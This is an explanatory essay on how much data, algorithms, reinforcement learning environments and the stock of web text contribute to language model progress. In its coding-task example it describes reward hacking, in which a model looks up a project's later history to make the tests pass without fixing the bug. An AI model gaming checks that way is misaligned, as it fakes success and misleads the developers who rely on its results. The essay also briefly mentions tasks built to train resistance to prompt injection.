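*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Steven Byrnes, 2026) gives rough numbers for a similar comparison. Andrej Karpathy's nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests but costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2, a 600-fold reduction in seven years. Byrnes suggests that lower hardware costs account for a factor of 6, better learning algorithms for 5, fitting the software to the chips for 2.5, and better data for 8. GPT-2 was trained on pages that Reddit users had linked to, while nanochat trains on FineWeb-Edu. The factors multiply to 600,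 but Byrnes did not measure them; he chose them to check that his account was plausible.

It is hard to separate the effects of data and algorithms by comparing existing models. In a reply to Byrnes, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a reader noted that DeepMind's Gopher (2021) matches the HellaSwag scores of two 2023 model families, Pythia and Cerebras-GPT, with about a tenth of the compute. The reader found no published technique that obviously explained this and thought the other two teams were behind DeepMind. Byrnes answered that Gopher's corpus had about 20 times as much text from books, but accepted that undisclosed methods or better tuning could also explain the difference.

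### Seven recipes and seven corpora

Millidge had proposed training old and new designs on old and new text, with the same compute, to test directly where the gains came from. He said he would bet on the text. On 8 September 2026, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author J. Han published an experiment of this kind.

For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han chose one openly published recipe (a model design and training method) and one public corpus. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The corpora range from OpenWebText, a 9-billion-token imitation of GPT-2's training text, to UltraFineWeb, whose makers used a classifier to predict which web pages would improve a model. Patel and Han then trained models on combinations of these recipes and corpora, with five compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP.

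At each budget they tried several model sizes and kept the one that best predicted unseen text from the same corpus. Every model had the same tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and the same length of text to work with. They also tuned the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters.

The study couldn't use loss to compare corpora, because repetitive text is easier to predict than varied text. Instead, it scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice, and used the scores to calculate the compute-equivalent gain of each newer corpus and recipe.

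| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Gain per year | Gain over six years |
|---|---|---|
| Newer corpus | 1.51 (1.45 to 1.57) | 12.0 |
| Newer recipe | 1.24 (1.19 to 1.29) | 3.7 |
| Both, as measured | 1.57 (1.49 to 1.65) | About 15 |
| Both, if the two gains multiplied | About 1.9 | About 44 |

The ranges cover one standard deviation. The six-year figure of 15 follows from the yearly rate of 1.57.

Patel and Han report that data contributed 3.24 times as much as models, the ratio of a 12.0-fold gain to a 3.7-fold gain. Because these gains multiply, it makes more sense to compare their logarithms. On that scale, data contributed about 1.9 times as much as models, or 66% of the total.

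### Do the two gains multiply?

Patel and Han conclude that the gains from data and from models are mostly independent. If that were true of compute savings, a developer who adopted both the 2025 recipe and the 2025 corpus would need about 44 times less compute than in 2019. The measured saving is about 15-fold. Measurement error doesn't easily explain the difference, because even the low ends of the two separate ranges combine to a 26-fold saving, which is above the joint range's high end of 20-fold.

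If the separate gains of 12.0 and 3.7 both start from the 2019 recipe and corpus, then the newer recipe saves a factor of 3.7 on the old text but only 1.25 on the new text (15 divided by 12). Likewise, the newer corpus saves a factor of 12 with the old recipe and about 4 with the new one. Averaging over the two orders in which the improvements could be made, as with the Shapley value, gives about 7 for data and 2.1 for the recipe. Data then accounts for 72% of the total, though the size of each gain depends on whether the other improvement has already been made.

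The claim of independence rests on a different calculation. Patel and Han fitted a formula to the scores of the 49 combinations at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The formula, in which each recipe and each corpus adds a fixed number of points, explained 88% of the variation in scores.

A fit that good can occur even when the two gains overlap heavily. On a hypothetical test where every tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points, and the 2019 model scores 0, the 12-fold gain from newer data would raise the score to 10.8, the 3.7-fold gain from newer algorithms would raise it to 5.7, and the 15-fold gain from both would raise it to 11.8. Without any overlap, the score with both would be 16.5. Yet the best additive formula for these four scores still explains 94% of their variation, because most of the variation comes from the large difference between the corpora.

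The real grid also had only one training run per combination, so some of the unexplained 12% is noise. It's fair to conclude that newer recipes generally help on old text and that newer text helps with old recipes, but a forecaster shouldn't multiply the two gains together.

### Small runs and easy tests

At the Chinchilla ratio, 10¹⁹ FLOP is enough to train a model with about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens. The frontier runs discussed earlier use about 50 million times as much compute. There are reasons to expect the value of better data to rise with that much more compute, and also reasons to expect it to fall.

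Patel and Han expect the gain to shrink, because large models can train on bad text with little harm and because a frontier run would have to repeat strictly filtered text dozens of times. The filtering studies described earlier support both points.

However, an experiment this small misses most of the benefit of having more text. A run of 5.8 billion tokens doesn't use up even OpenWebText, the smallest corpus in the study. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would have to go through OpenWebText more than 600 times, so a larger corpus would help it far more. The Pile, a corpus drawn from 22 sources including code, medical papers and court opinions, did much worse than OpenWebText, but Patel and Han expect it to do better in larger runs because it contains more text.

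The Pile's low score also shows how much the results depend on the choice of tests. Training on a lot of code and law does little to raise a model's score on general multiple-choice questions in English. Patel and Han say that tests of coding or problem-solving would probably have given very different numbers. In the terms used earlier, their 12-fold gain mostly measures quality and captures little of coverage. They also left out synthetic text and text that developers commission from experts. Most of the corpora they compared are different selections from the same web crawl.

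The experiment may undervalue algorithms even more. According to Patel and Han, research on model design probably contributed most by making very large training runs possible. As models grow, training can become unstable, run out of memory or become very slow, and many of the best-known inventions address those problems. They bring little benefit in a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP, which would have worked without them. The uncertainty about the recipes is also wider than the ranges show, because only the learning rate was tuned thoroughly. OLMo-2 came with settings that Ai2 had published for models of about this size, which may have favoured the newest recipe.

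A joint gain of 15 over six years is also much less than the 729 that 3 times a year would give. If that rate is right, the experiment misses a factor of about 49. Data's share of the total would then be between 29%, if the missing part came entirely from algorithms, and 88%, if it came entirely from data. The missing factor may also be an overestimate, because the six-year gain is only 11 at the bottom of Ho's interval. The experiment therefore supports a claim about small models and exam-style tests, but doesn't settle the question for frontier models.

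### Gains that grow with compute

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain. They replaced modern components of a 3.6-million-parameter transformer with older ones and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. For most components, using the older version required less than twice as much compute.

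They also compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older design that reads text in order and keeps a running summary. At small scale, the modern transformer, with its newer components, needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM. Multiplying the separate estimates gives 21.7, so these gains overlap too. With published estimates for other improvements, including a factor of about 3 for data, the total came to 76, which left a factor of 290 unexplained.

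Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes. Loss falls faster for the transformer as compute (C) rises. After subtracting the lowest possible loss, it is proportional to C^−0.093 for the transformer and C^−0.067 for the LSTM. With those exponents, every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute almost doubles the transformer's compute advantage. The transformer, invented in 2017, can therefore look like years of steady algorithmic progress simply because developers use it in larger and larger runs.

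To illustrate the problem, Byrnes imagines a world in which nobody improves the transformer after 2018. If its advantage over the LSTM grows tenfold by 2025 because of scale, he argues, the method used by Ho and colleagues would record a tenfold algorithmic gain over those years. In his later essay, Ho broadly accepts that this kind of scale-dependence affected his estimates.

The other large contributor in the new account is the change in how developers divide compute between parameters and data. In 2020, a team led by Jared Kaplan recommended putting most additional compute into larger models. The Chinchilla study corrected this in 2022, and the correction also helps more in larger training runs.

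Gundlach and colleagues extend these results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the level they use for 2023. They estimate a 352-fold gain from replacing LSTMs with Kaplan-style transformers, a 3.7-fold gain from Chinchilla, and a gain of about 2.6-fold from everything else they include. These multiply to a total gain of about 3,360-fold, and the first two account for 88% of it on a log scale.

The total leaves out data selection, so that 88% doesn't mean that data mattered little. The team ran no experiments on datasets, for the same reason that Patel and Han avoided using loss. They put the gain from data at no more than a factor of 3, mainly because most older web corpora in Li's DataComp-LM comparisons were within a factor of 3 of one another. They left this estimate out of the total because it was too uncertain. Citing Patel and Han, they say that newer datasets such as UltraFineWeb could have a larger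 effect.

The reconstruction falls short of the 22,000-fold gain by a factor of 6.5. The paper lists data selection as one possible reason, along with better tokenizers, many small inventions and errors in the extrapolation. If data accounted for the entire gap, it would explain 19% of the gain, measured in logarithms. But the gap isn't well measured. An earlier version of the paper put the reconstructed total at 6,930, which leaves a gap of about 3. If the difference between the two exponents is 25% smaller or larger than measured, and the curves are held in place at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the reconstructed total ranges from 485 to 35,860. At the low end, data could explain up to 38% of the 22,000-fold gain.

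Some readers of Millidge's essay took the gap as an estimate of what data contributed. Alex Fogelson, who co-wrote the paper, replied that the team does not claim that data must account for the gap, or that data explains the growth in capabilities more broadly.

The Chinchilla gain also depends on data, although the accounts attribute all of it to algorithms. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the Kaplan formula gives a model of 50 billion parameters trained on about 43 billion tokens, while the Chinchilla ratio gives about 10 billion parameters and 208 billion tokens. The better ratio was an algorithmic discovery, but a developer needed nearly five times as much text to benefit from it.

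### How far the two studies agree

The two studies seem to contradict each other, but they measure different things.

| | Patel and Han | Gundlach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2019 to 2025 | 2012 to 2023 |
| Starting point | GPT-2, already a transformer | LSTM |
| Measure | Scores on ten easy tests | Loss on one web corpus |
| Compute level of the main result | 10¹⁹ FLOP, by experiment | 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, by extrapolation |
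| Gain from data | 12.0 | At most 3, and not counted |

Much of the difference between the two studies comes from the periods they cover. Patel and Han start with GPT-2, after the switch to transformers, so they miss the largest gain in the other study. They also leave out the gain from Chinchilla, because they chose the best model size for every recipe, including the oldest. This made little difference at their scale, since by Gundlach's formula, following Kaplan's advice wastes almost no compute at 10¹⁹ FLOP.

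For the years they both cover, the two studies find that improvements to the transformer itself bring modest savings in small runs. Patel and Han find a factor of 3.7 for whole recipes up to 2025, and Gundlach and colleagues find 1.33 for four components that developers changed after 2017. Gundlach's study covers only the period up to 2023. A reader's reply to Byrnes lists many later inventions that the study didn't test, including a training method called Muon, which the reader credits with a factor of about 2.

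The choice of measure probably explains much of the disagreement about data. The comparisons of FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu showed that selecting data can raise exam scores a lot while doing little to improve how well a model predicts ordinary text. Ho's 22,000-fold estimate is based on text prediction, measured as loss on Wikipedia articles and an older standard text collection. So better data could have contributed little to that estimate and still be a large part of why chatbots got better at answering questions.

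The difference in scale is harder to resolve. Patel and Han would need larger runs to show that their result for data holds at larger scales. Gundlach's result for algorithms relies on extrapolating LSTM runs of less than 10¹⁷ FLOP by about five orders of magnitude. Ho calls an extrapolation this long heroic, and points out that the strength of the scale effect might change with scale.

The switch to transformers was probably worth more than any improvement in data since 2012, at least when judged by loss in large training runs. For small models judged on exam-style tests, better text has probably saved more compute since 2019 than better training recipes have. No comparable experiment exists for frontier models over the same years.

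Ho thinks data also better explains the most recent gains, because capabilities rose over the year before his essay without much growth in training compute. An advantage that appears only as compute grows can't easily explain that rise. Patel and Han attribute many of the gains of the last two years to reinforcement learning, which their experiment doesn't cover.

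## Do reinforcement learning environments raise capability independently of compute?

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model learns from its own attempts at tasks. The developer must supply the tasks and the compute for the attempts. The data are the tasks, each with a setting to work in and an automatic check of success. Developers call the setting an environment, and often use the same word for the task, setting and check together.

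### One coding task

For an Epoch AI newsletter, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and at companies that build environments. One of their examples is fixing a bug in a software project. Suppose a billing program charges tax twice on some invoices. The task then consists of:

- the project's files as they stood before anyone fixed the bug, with an instruction to fix it
- the actions open to the model, such as editing files, running commands and reading the output
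- a grader, which runs the tests that fail because of the bug, along with tests that passed before and should still pass.

The training software has the model attempt the task several times, say eight. Each attempt is a long text containing the model's reasoning, its commands and the computer's responses. An attempt scores 1 if all the tests pass and 0 otherwise.

The software then compares the attempts. In a common method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), it subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. If two of the eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success gets a value of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. The software adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely, in proportion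 to these values. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, because a program can verify each result.

If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every value is zero and the model learns nothing. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees therefore want tasks that the model solves at least 2 or 3% of the time. One suggested dropping a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time.

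Compute alone doesn't produce the training data. The model writes the attempts itself, but someone had to supply the files and tests that show which attempts fixed the bug. A developer that has no billing programs for the model to practise on can't get this information by buying more chips.

Tasks also differ in quality. If the project's files include its later history, the model can look up how the original programmers fixed the bug. The tests then pass, and training reinforces looking up the answer. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named protection against it as the most important measure of quality. Training on such a task with more compute only reinforces the shortcut.

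### Separating tasks from attempts

The compute for an RL run is roughly the number of tasks multiplied by the attempts at each task, the tokens per attempt and the operations per token. A developer can therefore double the compute by doubling either the tasks or the attempts at each task. To find out which of the two matters, researchers have to vary one and hold the other fixed.

Compute can partly make up for tasks of the wrong difficulty. If a model solves a task 2% of the time, 64 attempts have a 73% chance of producing at least one success. At 0.1%, the chance is 6%, but 1,000 attempts raise it to 63%. More attempts don't help with a task that the model can't solve at all, or one that it always solves.

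DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the experimental counterpart to DeepSeek-R1 (2025), used 100,000 GPU-hours (hours on one graphics chip) for RL, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute, according to Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. OpenAI increased RL compute about tenfold between its reasoning models o1 and o3, according to Epoch AI's reading of a chart from o3's launch. Scores on the chart rise with compute, but OpenAI may also have added new tasks between the two models, and the chart can't show how much of the rise came from them.

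### More attempts at the same tasks

In their main experiments, Khatri and colleagues held the tasks fixed. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 maths problems and tested it on 1,000 others from the same collection. More compute meant more passes over the same problems. Across all their experiments they used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, and found that the share of test problems solved, R, follows an S-shaped curve:

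R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, C is the RL compute, and C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain. B sets how steeply the curve rises. The team found a B of about 2 for its best recipe. At B = 2, a model needs three times C_mid to make 90% of its gain and ten times C_mid to make 99%.

The team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of its largest run, and it predicted the next 50,000 almost exactly. Compute can evidently keep improving a model for a long time without any new tasks. But the curve also has a ceiling, where more compute on those tasks brings almost no further improvement.

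The ceiling depends on more than what the data can teach. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Longer attempts and a larger model also raised it. When the team added coding problems in one experiment, scores in both maths and coding followed predictable curves. But the team never enlarged the collection of maths problems, so the results can't show how far new ones would have raised the ceiling. One hint that they might have raised it is that the ceiling went up when the team stopped giving the model problems it already solved at least 90% of the time. Attempts at those problems had been using compute without teaching the model much.

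Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) report a result more favourable to compute in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. They trained Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on mathematics problems. In one set of runs, they kept the total number of problems presented fixed but varied how many were distinct. One run might use every problem once, while another used a twenty-fifth of them 25 times each. Repeating problems up to 25 times hardly changed final performance. At 100 repeats, the model overfitted, learning the particular problems at the expense of new ones.

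On this evidence, a developer can do without 96% of its maths problems if it has the compute to repeat the rest. However, the team gave each smaller set the same range of difficulty as the full one, and every problem was still mathematics. A developer may therefore not need more of the same kind of data, but the experiment didn't test whether a model can do without whole kinds of task.

Researchers also disagree about whether returns to RL compute level off. Tan's team fitted a power law with no ceiling, although it found that the advantage of larger models shrank beyond 32 billion parameters. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared a curve with a ceiling to one that rises steadily with the logarithm of compute. The two curves were often nearly indistinguishable over the first 200 training steps. When the team continued training to step 350, almost doubling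 the compute, a model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the steadily rising curve, while one trained on mathematics and code levelled off. Predictions were reliable for maths tests and much less so for coding and planning.

Toby Ord estimates in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that returns to RL compute are low for the large commercial models. Using benchmark results for OpenAI's reasoning models, he finds that increasing RL compute 10,000-fold typically improves performance as much as letting the model use 100 times more compute when it answers. Developers could make the early increases because they started with so little RL compute, but Ord expects further increases of that size to become impractical soon.

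### More varied tasks at the same compute

The most direct test of data came out this month. In *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters to do tasks using software tools. Each run used 256,000 pairings of a task with an environment, eight attempts at each pairing, and 1,000 updates to the model. To measure the effect of data, they varied the number of different tasks or environments in the pairings over a 32-fold range, while the number of tokens changed by less than 4%. In separate runs, they varied the number of attempts at each pairing, which changes the compute.

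They fitted a power law to each input, with error measured as the negative logarithm of the success rate. The table gives their exponents for the 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics with a Python tool. The last column shows how doubling an input changes the part of the error that this input can reduce.

| Input | Exponent | Effect of doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Different environments | 0.41 | 25% less error |
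| Different tasks | 0.26 | 16% less error |
| Attempts at each pairing | 0.11 | 7% less error |

Doubling the attempts roughly doubles the compute, while doubling the environments or tasks leaves it almost unchanged. When the team equalised the compute, the exponent for attempts fell to 0.07 or 0.08. They report the same order in all 21 combinations of model, training method and subject. Extra tasks helped little when there were only a few environments.

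The environments for maths tasks all used Python but differed in details such as whether Python remembered results from one command to the next. Software engineering environments could also differ in the project itself. With 64 environments and the same compute, a model trained on 64 variants of one project succeeded on 18.0% of tasks from unfamiliar projects, while a model trained on eight variants of each of eight projects succeeded on 26.1%. Changing only the content, such as using a different bug in the same project, had very little effect. These results are good evidence that broader coverage raises capability at fixed compute.

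The gain looks smaller when measured in compute. In the team's final test, a 14-billion-parameter model succeeded 51.3% of the time when trained on the recommended mix of environments, tasks and attempts, and 42.9% of the time when almost the whole budget went into repeated attempts. The recommended mix needed about 60% of the compute to match that lower score, a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.7. Reaching the higher score through repeated attempts might take far more than 1.7 times the compute, because extra attempts help so little. The runs were also small. The largest used about 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, a fifth of what it took to train phi-1, and nobody knows whether the exponents hold at the frontier.

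He et al.'s result for tasks seems to conflict with Tan et al.'s finding that a twenty-fifth of the problems was enough. The difference may come from how many problems each team started with. Tan et al. had more than 50,000 problems, so a twenty-fifth would still be about 2,000. He et al. centred their experiments on about 10,000 tasks and varied the number 32-fold, so some runs probably used only a few hundred. Both results could be right if repetition does harm only below a certain number of tasks.

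Other 2026 experiments also find benefits from variety, with looser controls:

- *Agent-World* (2026) raised the number of training environments from 0 to 1,978, and the average score on four tests of tool use rose from 18.4% to 38.5%. Most of the gain came from the first 500. A rise like this measures the effect of data alone only if every run uses the same compute.
- *CUA-Gym* (2026) added environments for computer-use agents, which operate ordinary software, while keeping the total amount of training data fixed. The gain was modest. The models in this comparison learned by imitating a stronger model, because repeating the experiment with RL would have cost too much.
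- *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compared 25,000 real contest problems with 20,000 synthetic ones spread over four environments. The synthetic set gave better results on mathematics, which neither set taught directly. It also gave a better chance of solving a coding problem within ten tries.
- *EnvFactory* (2026) used only 85 environments and 2,575 tasks, and its models still outperformed models trained on far more. Scores rose more between 50 and 75 environments than between 75 and 85. The paper treats this as diminishing returns, but the first step added 25 environments and the second only 10.

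Counts of environments can also mislead. *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026) points out that researchers usually measure diversity by surface features, such as the wording of a task or the kind of website it uses. Two shopping sites may look different but require the same steps, in which case the second adds to the count without teaching the model much.

### Does training on some tasks help with others?

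How much a developer gains from a new environment depends on transfer, meaning improvement on tasks the model didn't train on. If training on mathematics made models better at everything, a developer could put all its RL compute into mathematics, where tasks are easy to make and check, and compute would be the main limit. If skills don't transfer, each kind of work needs its own environments.

Cheng and colleagues trained two models, Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma-3-12B, on the same 48,000 maths problems. Both improved at maths, but on many other tasks one model got better and the other got worse. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training improved its coding but not its performance in general. Tan's team likewise found steady gains on unfamiliar maths tests and very small gains in coding and science, while the larger models got worse at logic puzzles.

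Cheng's explanation is that RL mostly changes which of its existing strategies a model uses. Across solutions to 240 questions, the team found that the average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 before training to 2.66 after. Performance in another subject improves if training favours a strategy that subject needs, and falls if training suppresses one. The same training can therefore help one model and hurt another, because the two used different strategies beforehand.

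About 13% of the trained model's solutions used a strategy that didn't appear in 16 attempts by the original model at the same question. This doesn't prove that the trained model learned anything new, because a strategy that the original model uses 1% of the time has an 85% chance of not appearing in 16 attempts.

A related test counts how many problems a model solves at least once in 1,024 attempts. In Cheng's experiments, RL often raised the success rate on a single attempt but lowered the number of problems solved within 1,024, especially in mathematics. But training Qwen on maths raised both measures on a planning puzzle called BoxNet, from 3.8% to 9.9% on one attempt and from 34% to 51% over 1,024. RL can therefore make a wider range of problems solvable in practice, most often where the original model rarely succeeded.

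Training seems to transfer better between similar kinds of work. In the software results from He, for example, the test projects were unfamiliar but the work was the same. The synthetic coding problems that helped with mathematics are an exception, and they covered four different kinds of reasoning. The evidence so far suggests that a limited sample of software projects can be enough to teach a model software engineering, but it gives little reason to expect that software projects alone will teach it accounting.

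### How little each attempt teaches

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord gives a theoretical reason to expect narrow gains from reinforcement learning (RL). He compares the most information a model could learn from each token in pre-training and in RL.

In pretraining, every token provides information, because the model predicts it and is then trained on the actual token. Picking one token out of a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes roughly 16 bits. Late in pretraining, the model can predict most of the text, so a typical token provides only about 3 bits. In RL with a pass-or-fail grader, a whole attempt provides at most one bit. If the attempt is 10,000 tokens long, that is at most 0.0001 bits per token. An attempt at a task that takes a person an hour or two might run to a million tokens, which lowers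 the maximum per token by another factor of 100.

A pass-or-fail attempt provides at most one bit of information, and only when the model succeeds half the time. On a task with a 2% success rate, the result is usually predictable, so an attempt provides about 0.14 bits on average.

Ord concludes that RL can teach a narrow skill in great depth but is unlikely to produce the breadth that came from pretraining. When developers trained on the whole web, models picked up thousands of skills that nobody had aimed for. He expects RL to produce fewer of these unplanned skills, so he thinks progress on the benchmarks that developers target will be a weaker sign of other abilities.

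He lists several weaknesses in his argument. The figures are upper limits, and models may not reach them in either kind of training. Graders can give partial credit, which provides more information per attempt. One bit of information about whether a program works may also be worth more than many bits about the exact wording of a forum comment.

Cheng's account suggests another reason RL can achieve a lot with so little information. Choosing one of eight strategies takes only three bits. If pretraining has already taught the model to carry out all eight, learning which one to use could greatly improve its score. RL would then depend heavily on what pretraining had covered, and would help least where the model has no useful strategy to choose.

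In Ord's argument, compute is still a limit alongside data, because long tasks take a great deal of compute. At $15 per million tokens, 64 attempts of a million tokens each cost $960 in total and yield at most 64 bits of information. A developer with an excellent collection of month-long tasks might not be able to afford enough attempts at them.

### What a task costs

Most of Barber and Denain's interviewees who gave a price put a single task at between $200 and $2,000, with rare and complex software tasks reaching $20,000. At the usual prices, the about 10,000 tasks at the centre of He's experiments would cost $2 million to $20 million. Environments cost extra when they imitate a commercial product. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, reports that a copy of a website costs about $20,000 and says OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. One interviewee put a high-quality copy of a complex product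 such as the messaging program Slack at around $300,000. A single copy can support hundreds of tasks. Developers pay four or five times as much for exclusive use of a task or environment.

*Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025), published by the environment company Mechanize, argues that these prices are reasonable compared with the cost of using the tasks. Erdil and colleagues expected that within a year an attempt at a task would use about 500,000 tokens. At $15 per million tokens and 64 attempts per task, each task would cost $480 in compute for one training run and $2,400 for five. The token price is what xAI charged customers for its model Grok 4. It includes any profit margin, so the actual cost of the attempts may be a good deal lower.

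Mechanize argues that data and compute are complements, so each is worth more when there is more of the other. A developer that spends $2,400 running a task gains little by saving a few hundred dollars on making it if the task then has a badly written grader. Mechanize sells environments and benefits if developers believe this, but the argument fits Khatri's ceiling, in which returns to compute fall when the tasks stay the same.

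Some people make the stronger claim that developers have so far scaled RL with poor environments, and that good ones will soon make progress much faster. The essay *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* describes this view sceptically. One reason for doubt is that developers have presumably been improving their environments all along. If so, the existing trend already includes the benefit, and further improvements might be needed just to keep up the present pace.

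People who make environments disagree about what limits production. Peter McIntyre is the chief executive of Trajectory Labs, which builds environments for several leading AI developers. He says in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* that the main shortage is of human expertise. His company makes tasks that train models to resist prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in the text a model reads. He needs people who are very good at attacking AI systems to write these tasks, and there are few to hire. He warns that if a company tries to go too fast, "you'll just produce slop".

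One founder told Barber and Denain nearly the opposite, that finding experts isn't hard but managing them and checking their work is. A researcher at a smaller developer said it was difficult to make sure contractors don't simply have a language model do the work. The disagreement over whether experts are hard to find probably reflects different fields. Many people can write a realistic spreadsheet task, but few can devise a new attack on a frontier model. A developer can add spreadsheet tasks by hiring more people and supervising them well, while spending more on new attacks mostly raises the price of the same few experts.

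### Environments built by models

Models can already do much of the building for a tiny fraction of these prices. In He's comparison of published methods, a model-built environment cost about $4.10 and a model-written task cost about $0.18, which is less than a thousandth of the price of the cheapest human-made task in the interviews. These products are simpler than a commercial copy of Slack. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many developers use a model to hastily build a buggy imitation of a website, and that such environments are useless for training.

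He and colleagues measured the value of synthetic data by mixing it with real data in different proportions. In an equal mix, 100 synthetic environments built by the best method were worth about 71 real ones. One hundred synthetic tasks were worth between 51 and 57 real ones, depending on which of three methods produced them, and 100 synthetic attempts were worth only 31 to 42. Performance fell 5% below the level for real data alone when synthetic environments outnumbered real ones by about 9 to 1. The same drop occurred at about 3 to 1 for tasks and 1.4 to 1 for attempts.

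The team's explanation is that errors are easier to detect in some kinds of data than in others. An environment is a program, so one that a model writes badly will often crash or return an error. A model-written task can be unrealistic even if it has a grader. Synthetic attempts reflect the model's own habits, so training on them reinforces its mistakes. If these limits hold more widely, models can expand a stock of real environments several-fold but can't replace it.

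Mechanize's *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* proposes another approach, "replication training", in which a model has to reproduce an existing piece of software. The original software defines success, so nobody has to invent the task. Mechanize thinks this could supply the tens of thousands of years of task experience it considers necessary for broad ability. It acknowledges that thorough tests still take a lot of engineering work and that programmers seldom have to copy software exactly.

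Cheap synthetic tasks also change which data is the best value. He's team found that models learn more from a new real setting, such as another software project, than from a variation on an old one, but that the new setting is the best use of money only if it costs less than about $40. A $20,000 website copy costs 500 times that. The $40 figure comes from very small training runs, and a developer spending thousands of dollars of compute on each task could justify paying far more. Still, developers have a strong incentive to generate more tasks in familiar settings, even though these add the least coverage.

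Whether that will be enough depends on transfer. Tom Davidson, whose compute-centric forecast was discussed earlier, told Transformer that he expects AI systems to learn mostly from digital environments. He thinks a system that quickly masters several unrelated fields will have acquired a general way of learning and will need only a little human data for the next one. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy organisation GovAI, replies that much of what people know about skills such as running a research programme exists only in their heads. A model can't build a realistic environment for work it has no record of. The weak transfer between subjects supports Reed's view for current training methods. These experiments can't test Davidson's prediction, because it concerns a better method that doesn't exist yet.

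## Is training text running out, and what would that do to scaling?

Pretraining still depends mostly on text that people wrote for other reasons, and the supply grows slowly. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) puts the growth of web text at 3% a year, while pretraining compute grows fourfold each year. At the Chinchilla ratio, four times the compute requires twice the text. Demand can outgrow supply only while developers still have unused text, so when the text runs out depends on the size of the existing stock.

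### How much text there is

The best-known estimate comes from Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?* They largely rewrote the paper in 2024, and in the newer version they work out the stock in five steps:

1. **Pages.** They searched Google for 100 words whose frequency on web pages they already knew. If a word appears on one page in 1,000 and Google reports 250 million results, its index holds about 250 billion pages. That was their median, with a 95% interval of 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.
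2. **Tokens per page.** An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes, which makes 1,750 tokens.
3. **Raw stock.** These central values multiply to about 440 trillion tokens. After allowing for the uncertainty in each number, the team arrived at a median of 510 trillion and an interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.
4. **Quality.** From studies of filtering, they judged that developers can use between 10 and 40% of deduplicated web text without hurting the model much. That leaves roughly 100 trillion tokens.
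5. **Repetition.** A model can read the same text more than once, which they counted as multiplying the stock by 3 to 5.

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), a summary for Epoch AI, estimates the stock of training text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. This figure already accounts for repetition, since it represents roughly 100 trillion different tokens, each used about three times. A forecaster who adds a bonus for repetition to the 300 trillion therefore counts it twice.

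The quality correction is the least certain step. It assumes that the usable share of the web is fixed, but the filtering experiments described earlier suggest that larger training runs can benefit from text that smaller ones should discard. Raising the share from 20% to 40% would double the estimated stock of usable text.

Villalobos's team also estimated several sources outside the indexed web:

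| Source | Tokens, or the equivalent | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Closed social media platforms | About 760 trillion | Privacy, low quality, rival owners |
| Instant messages | Over 1,000 trillion | Privacy, unknown quality |
| Images | About 300 trillion | Unclear how much they teach a language model |
| Video | About 1,350 trillion | The same |

The video figure is especially rough. It assumes that people upload 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute for ten years, that YouTube holds 7% of the total, and that each second of video amounts to 30 tokens. Those inputs actually multiply to about 4,000 trillion tokens. But people speak at no more than about 5 tokens a second, so if most of the useful content is in the words, the total is nearer 700 trillion.

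Villalobos and colleagues estimate that adding all private text would delay the point when training text runs out by only about a year and a half, and they doubt that anyone could use all of it. Using it all would be a grave violation of privacy, and no single developer controls all the platforms that hold it.

### When demand would reach the supply

The largest training sets in 2024 held about 10 trillion tokens, and dataset sizes had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, they would grow 30-fold in just under four years and use up the available text in 2028. Villalobos and colleagues combined this extrapolation with a second one, which projected training compute and used the Chinchilla ratio to convert it to tokens. The combined median is still 2028, and the 2024 summary gives an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032.

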